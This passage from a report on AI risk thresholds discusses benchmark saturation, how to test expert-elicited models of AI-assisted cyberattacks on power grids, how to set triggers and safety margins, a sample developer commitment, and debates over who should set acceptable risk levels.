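Capability scores in these risk models go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench tasks in May 2024. The best AI systems solved about 20 per cent in early 2025 and 55 to 60 per cent by that autumn. If scores had kept rising at the same rate, they would have reached 100 per cent in the summer of 2026, so the best current systems are probably at or near the maximum score. BountyBench scores had more room to rise in October 2025, when the best score in SaferAI's models was 12.5 per cent.

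SaferAI's risk models have no level above saturation, so every factor that depends on Cybench has the same value for a system that only just solves the hardest Cybench task as for one that is far more capable. Beyond that point, the estimated risk can rise only through the factors that depend on BountyBench, and it stops rising once systems master that benchmark too.

This affects the threshold only if the limit is above the highest risk on the curve. In the blackout example, the highest level has a risk of 45 per cent, so a system beyond it is clearly over a limit of 1 per cent, whatever its exact risk. But if the experts had answered questions only about levels 0 and 1, the highest risk on the curve would be 0.7 per cent, and a developer who treated every more capable system as level 1 would never reach the threshold.

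Extending the curve is also unreliable. The rate of blackouts rises by a factor of 1.8 between level 0 and level 1. If it kept rising at that pace, the annual risk would be 1.3 per cent at level 2 and 2.3 per cent at level 3. The experts' estimates in the full example are 3.5 and 15 per cent, because the AI system starts to help with harder steps, a change that an extended curve cannot show. SaferAI's human experts were also least certain about saturation, so even the last point on the curve is a poor basis for extending it.

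Developers and governments have to make decisions about systems that nobody has placed on a risk curve. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June. It found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This comparison would give an estimate of risk only if Opus 4.6 were already on a curve. In August, Z.ai judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

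The best remedy is to add harder tasks and question the experts again before systems reach the top of the scale. An index like Epoch's can keep rising as researchers add new benchmarks, but experts may find it harder to imagine how a system that scores 190 could help a criminal than how a system that solves a particular hacking task could. Until new estimates are ready, a developer can treat any system at the top of the scale as having crossed the threshold, unless other evidence shows that its risk is within the limit.

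## Testing the model and writing it into a commitment

Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted blackouts or epidemics the way insurers check a flood model against decades of flood records, because the model exists to help prevent the events that would test it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested ways to test parts of a model, though they did not solve this problem. A developer can run those tests and then write a commitment that allows for what the tests miss.

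### How little a quiet year shows

At level 2 of the blackout example, the model predicts 0.036 successful attacks a year. Suppose a rival model predicts ten times as many. The probability of a year without a blackout is exp(−0.036), or 96 per cent, under the first model and exp(−0.36), or 70 per cent, under the second. A year without a blackout therefore favours the first model by only about 1.4 to 1. Someone who gave the rival model a 10 per cent chance of being right should lower that to 7 per cent. It would take more than nine such years to favour the first model by 20 to 1, but developers replace their AI systems within months.

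A blackout would be much stronger evidence, favouring the rival model by 8.5 to 1 and raising its probability from 10 to 49 per cent. A developer should therefore reconsider its model after a single event, but not treat a clean record as proof that its threshold is safe.

Near misses can help test the model because they are more common. The model predicts 3 × 20% = 0.6 break-ins a year. A rival model with ten times as many attempts predicts six, so a year without any break-ins favours the first model by about 220 to 1. If companies notice and report only one break-in in ten, a year without any reports favours it by only 1.7 to 1. Counting break-ins cannot test a rival model in which intruders are instead ten times as likely to cut the supply once inside, because both models then predict the same number of break-ins. Jackson and colleagues add that incident records often leave out whether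 the attackers used AI.

### Sensitivity analysis and trials of single steps

Sensitivity analysis shows which errors would change the threshold. In the blackout example, the threshold stays at level 2 as long as the true rate at level 1 is less than 1.4 times the estimate and the true rate at level 2 is more than 0.28 times the estimate. Because the three factors multiply, a 50 per cent underestimate of any of them at level 1 would be enough to lower the threshold. But some estimates are likely to be further off than others. Suppose experts think that the true level 1 figures could be as high as 2.5 attempts a year instead of 2, a 16 per cent chance of breaking in instead of 12, and a 9 per cent chance of then cutting the supply instead of 3. These would multiply the rate by 1.25, 1.33 and 3 respectively. Modellers should study the last step first, because only that error could change the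 threshold by itself.

Modellers can also rank the factors by their share of the increase in risk, as SaferAI did, and check whether the ranking is stable. If leaving out one expert changes the order, advice about which step to defend depends on that person. A stable order shows only that the model is consistent, since all the experts could share the same mistake.

Trials can test a step directly. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of randomised trials with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model. For example, researchers could give 50 teams a level 2 system and ask them to break into a copy of an electricity company's network. The model predicts that 20 per cent, or ten teams, will succeed. If that is the true rate, there is about a 97 per cent chance that between five and 16 teams will succeed, so 25 successes would be strong evidence that the estimate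 was wrong for that network. Real companies' defences may be better or worse than the copy's.

### Seven kinds of validity

*A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) adapts seven kinds of validity from psychology, where researchers also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. Pitchforth and Mengersen developed the framework while building a network to model how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. The table applies the framework to a model of cyberattacks on electricity companies.

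| Validity | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit existing research? | Compare its steps with published work on industrial control systems |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Ask experts who did not help to build it |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | Look for missing routes, such as a bribed employee |
| Concurrent | Does part of it behave like the same part of another model? | Compare the break-in step with that of a ransomware model based on incident data |
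| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Compare it with a model of attacks on water companies |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Compare it with a model of invoice fraud |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system would? | Set the number of attempts to zero and check that blackouts stop |

Face validity is the weakest test, especially if modellers ask the same experts who supplied the probabilities to review the model, because people rarely disagree with their own judgements. Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend keeping some experts back for the review. If there are too few experts for that, modellers can ask each one to assess the answers from a rival's point of view. In another test, experts see several versions of the model and try to identify the one built from the elicited answers.

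The discriminant test could be especially useful for AI. If experts estimate that each rise in capability increases invoice fraud and blackouts by the same factor, they may be expressing a general view of AI instead of thinking about each attack. The last row of the table is an extreme-conditions test, which sets a variable to a value where the right answer is obvious. Modellers could also check that the estimated risk returns to its baseline when the AI system gives attackers no help.

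Pitchforth and Mengersen had not yet applied the full framework to their airport network. They describe validity as accumulating evidence, with no final pass mark. Even a model that passes all seven tests could be wrong by a factor of ten if the models it resembles share its assumptions.

### Choosing the trigger and the margin

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a trigger that outsiders could check. Extra safeguards would apply once a system completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers must fix in advance the number of trials, the surrounding software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). Fixing the budget matters because success rates keep rising as it grows.

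Their rule applies when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they use, a single success is always enough. GPT-5.5, with two successes in ten trials, and Claude Mythos Preview, with six in ten, both met the condition in April 2026. But a system that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Using the upper end instead would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would need 59 trials without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 5 per cent.

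Anterola and colleagues deliberately keep this trigger separate from their estimates of harm, many of which rest on their own illustrative assumptions. New estimates would therefore not change the trigger, but the trigger also doesn't show how much risk people would be accepting. A developer could get much of the same stability by deriving the trigger from a risk model and leaving it unchanged until the next review.

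Developers also need a rule for uncertain test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Let F be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the net loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed. The developer should act if the probability that the system has crossed the threshold is more than:

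F / (F + M)

If F is $2 million and M is $18 million, the developer should act once there is a 10 per cent chance that the true capability is above the threshold. This happens when the 90th percentile of the capability estimate reaches the threshold.

This percentile also determines the margin for weak testing. Suppose a system's score on the 40-task benchmark used earlier is the number of the hardest task it solves. If risk grows exponentially between level 1 (a score of 10) and level 2 (a score of 20), it first exceeds 1 per cent at a score of 13. If later, more thorough tests have raised a system's score by at most two points in nine cases out of ten, the margin is two points.

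Systems can also improve after a test, as users build better tools around them. If this lets a system complete one more task each month and the developer tests every three months, the developer needs a further margin of three tasks. Together, the margins lower the trigger from task 13 to task 8. Monthly tests would raise the trigger to task 10, so a developer who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to test more often.

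### When to update, and who can change the assumptions

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that modellers should update a risk model when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Examples include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, and evidence that a central assumption is wrong. Participants also recommended recording every assumption, the evidence for it, and how confident the modellers are in it.

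Modellers could state what evidence would count against each entry. In the model, for example, criminals using a level 1 system make two attempts a year on average. If that is right, only about 5 per cent of years will have five or more attempts, so modellers could agree to review the estimate after any such year. But if the true average were four, 63 per cent of years would still have fewer than five attempts, so the developer should also set a date for a full review.

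A developer could also revise its assumptions to release a system that has crossed the threshold, and each change might look reasonable by itself. At level 2, the annual risk would fall from 3.5 per cent to just under 1 per cent if the developer lowered the number of attempts from 3 to 2, the chance of breaking in from 20 per cent to 13 per cent, and the chance of cutting the supply from 6 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

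Outsiders may not notice such changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts failed to clearly identify 64 per cent of the important changes to commitments. The figure was 30 per cent under a looser standard that accepted any mention of the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to identify these than changes that strengthened one. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and nobody besides Zhu checked it independently by hand.

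The EU's Code requires companies to send regulators each update, and California requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change. Neither requires a list of every change, but Zhu recommends adding one. Anthropic already publishes versions of its policy with every edit marked. For a risk model, the list should also give the threshold before and after each change.

### A sample commitment

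The commitment below combines these parts for the blackout example. The figures are invented, and the safeguard requirements assume that blocked attackers give up.

1. The annual risk that criminals black out a region with this kind of attack must not exceed 1 per cent, a limit set by the regulator.
2. Before each release, and every three months afterwards, a tester chosen by the regulator will run the 40-task benchmark with the system's safeguards switched off. The tester will publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the software in advance.
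3. The tester will add five tasks to the score, two for weak testing and three for progress before the next test. The safeguards must meet the requirement in the table.
4. If they do not, the developer will not release the system, or will suspend access within 24 hours if it has already done so. It will inform the regulator immediately and the public within 30 days.
5. Independent modellers will update the risk model every year. They will also do so within 60 days of a successful attack, five recorded attempts in a year, a trial result outside the predicted range, or a system's score reaching 36. Until they finish, the developer will meet the next stricter requirement in the table.
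6. A change that lowers the threshold will apply immediately. A change that raises it will apply only to systems whose training starts after an outside reviewer has accepted it. The developer will publish every changed assumption and its effect on the threshold.

| Score in the test | Score with margin | Successful attacks that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 12 or lower | No requirement |
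| 8–15 | 13–20 | 73% |
| 16–25 | 21–30 | 95% |
| 26–35 | 31–40 | 99% |
| 36 or higher | Above 40 | No release |

If the old threshold was too strict, the last clause will require a finished system to have safeguards that it could safely do without. An exception for urgent cases would avoid this, but the developer would have a strong incentive to call its own case urgent. The fourth clause cannot work for open-weight systems, because the developer cannot withdraw them. Those systems would have to score 7 or lower.

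Anterola and colleagues point out that thresholds like these are easier to verify than to enforce. No existing body can penalise a company for crossing an industry-wide threshold, and California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. A company that adopted the sample commitment under that law could later replace the commitment, so the sixth clause would need separate legal backing.

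### Who decides how much risk to tolerate

A risk model cannot determine whether a 1 per cent risk is acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The table gives their average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
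|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
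| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts doubted strict rules mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. They agreed much more strongly that a company should add safeguards when a system crosses a capability threshold (1.23). The sample commitment fits these views fairly well, because its strict rule depends on a test score, while the risk estimate helps to set that score. However, the survey took place before SaferAI published its numerical models, and the survey questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

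The experts also favoured setting two limits. Risk above the upper limit would be unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit would need no further reduction. Between the two, companies would add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With limits of 0.5 and 1 per cent in the blackout example, level 0 would need no further safeguards, level 1 would need any safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate, and level 2 would need enough safeguards to bring its risk below 1 per cent.

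SB 53 leaves more of the choice to companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. This works well for estimating risk, where companies have most of the expertise, but less well for choosing the limit, because the people who might be harmed have no say.

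### Objections to using numbers

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and make an estimate look more exact than it is. Publishing ranges helps, and so does reporting which estimates would have to change, and by how much, to move the threshold. Verbal ratings such as "low" don't remove the uncertainty, and they are harder to check than numbers.

Deep uncertainty is harder to address because ranges for the existing factors do not cover mistakes such as choosing the wrong steps or missing a whole type of attack. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the workshop participants that the field needs several models. Different decisions need different models, and comparing models built on different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. Even if the models give different estimates of the risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them.

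Suppose three models estimate the annual risk at level 1 as 0.5, 0.7 and 3 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 1.4 per cent, so a 1 per cent limit sets the threshold at level 1, although two of the three models would set it at level 2. The developer should publish all three results and find out why the third is so high. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, but AI risk modellers have no such record. They also cannot treat agreement as strong evidence if the models relied on the same experts.

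Ziosi and colleagues describe an alternative called robust decision making, in which decision makers test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but its value for AI is largely untested. If a release had to be acceptable under every imaginable model, probably none would be allowed.

Another objection is that companies will adjust their risk models until the results permit release. Fixing the assumptions and giving the work to outsiders both make this harder. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first model and independent evaluators to challenge it. They also said that no organisation should both work for a developer and audit it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that insurers could also provide independent estimates.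 The US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

How much risk to tolerate is a political choice, and some critics argue that a risk model disguises it as a technical one. Every threshold involves this choice, including one based on intuition. A model makes the choice easier to see if the limit is a separate number that the public can debate, but disguises it if the modellers pick the limit themselves.

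### Words, bands, safety cases and bans

Qualitative thresholds work where there is too little evidence for numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that the public evidence was insufficient. Qualitative thresholds are also quicker to write and can cover dangers that nobody has modelled. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, listed some capabilities for investigation without setting any threshold, partly because those capabilities might also benefit defenders. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a developer can see it is approaching a threshold when that threshold is a number.

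Experts can give broad probability bands more easily than precise estimates, and the bands can support a threshold if one of their boundaries matches the limit. With bands of 0.1 to 1 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent, level 1 of the blackout example falls in the lower band and level 2 in the upper one, which is enough to apply a 1 per cent limit. But bands are of little use for calculating how strong the safeguards must be, because safeguards for a system in the upper band might need to stop anywhere from almost none to 90 per cent of attacks.

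A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It can include details that a general risk model leaves out, such as how a company's monitoring works. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases suit mature technologies better than AI, where many risks are poorly understood, and that they could create a false sense of security. Jackson and colleagues think safety cases complement risk models, whose estimates can serve as evidence in the argument. Under the sample commitment, a developer could use a safety case to show that its safeguards stop 73 per cent of attacks.

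A ban, or red line, rules out a capability regardless of safeguards. It needs no estimate of probability and is harder for a company to argue its way past. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were more willing to pause development over a red line (1.27) than over a capability threshold for which a company lacked the safeguards (0.83). Bans make the most sense when the harm would be irreversible and no available safeguard could reduce the risk enough.

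Bans still need a test and a precise definition. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which leaves open what counts as substantial. They also proposed that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Whether that breaches the second limit depends on how well the simulation represents a real company's defences, so even a ban relies on some of the same evidence as a risk model.
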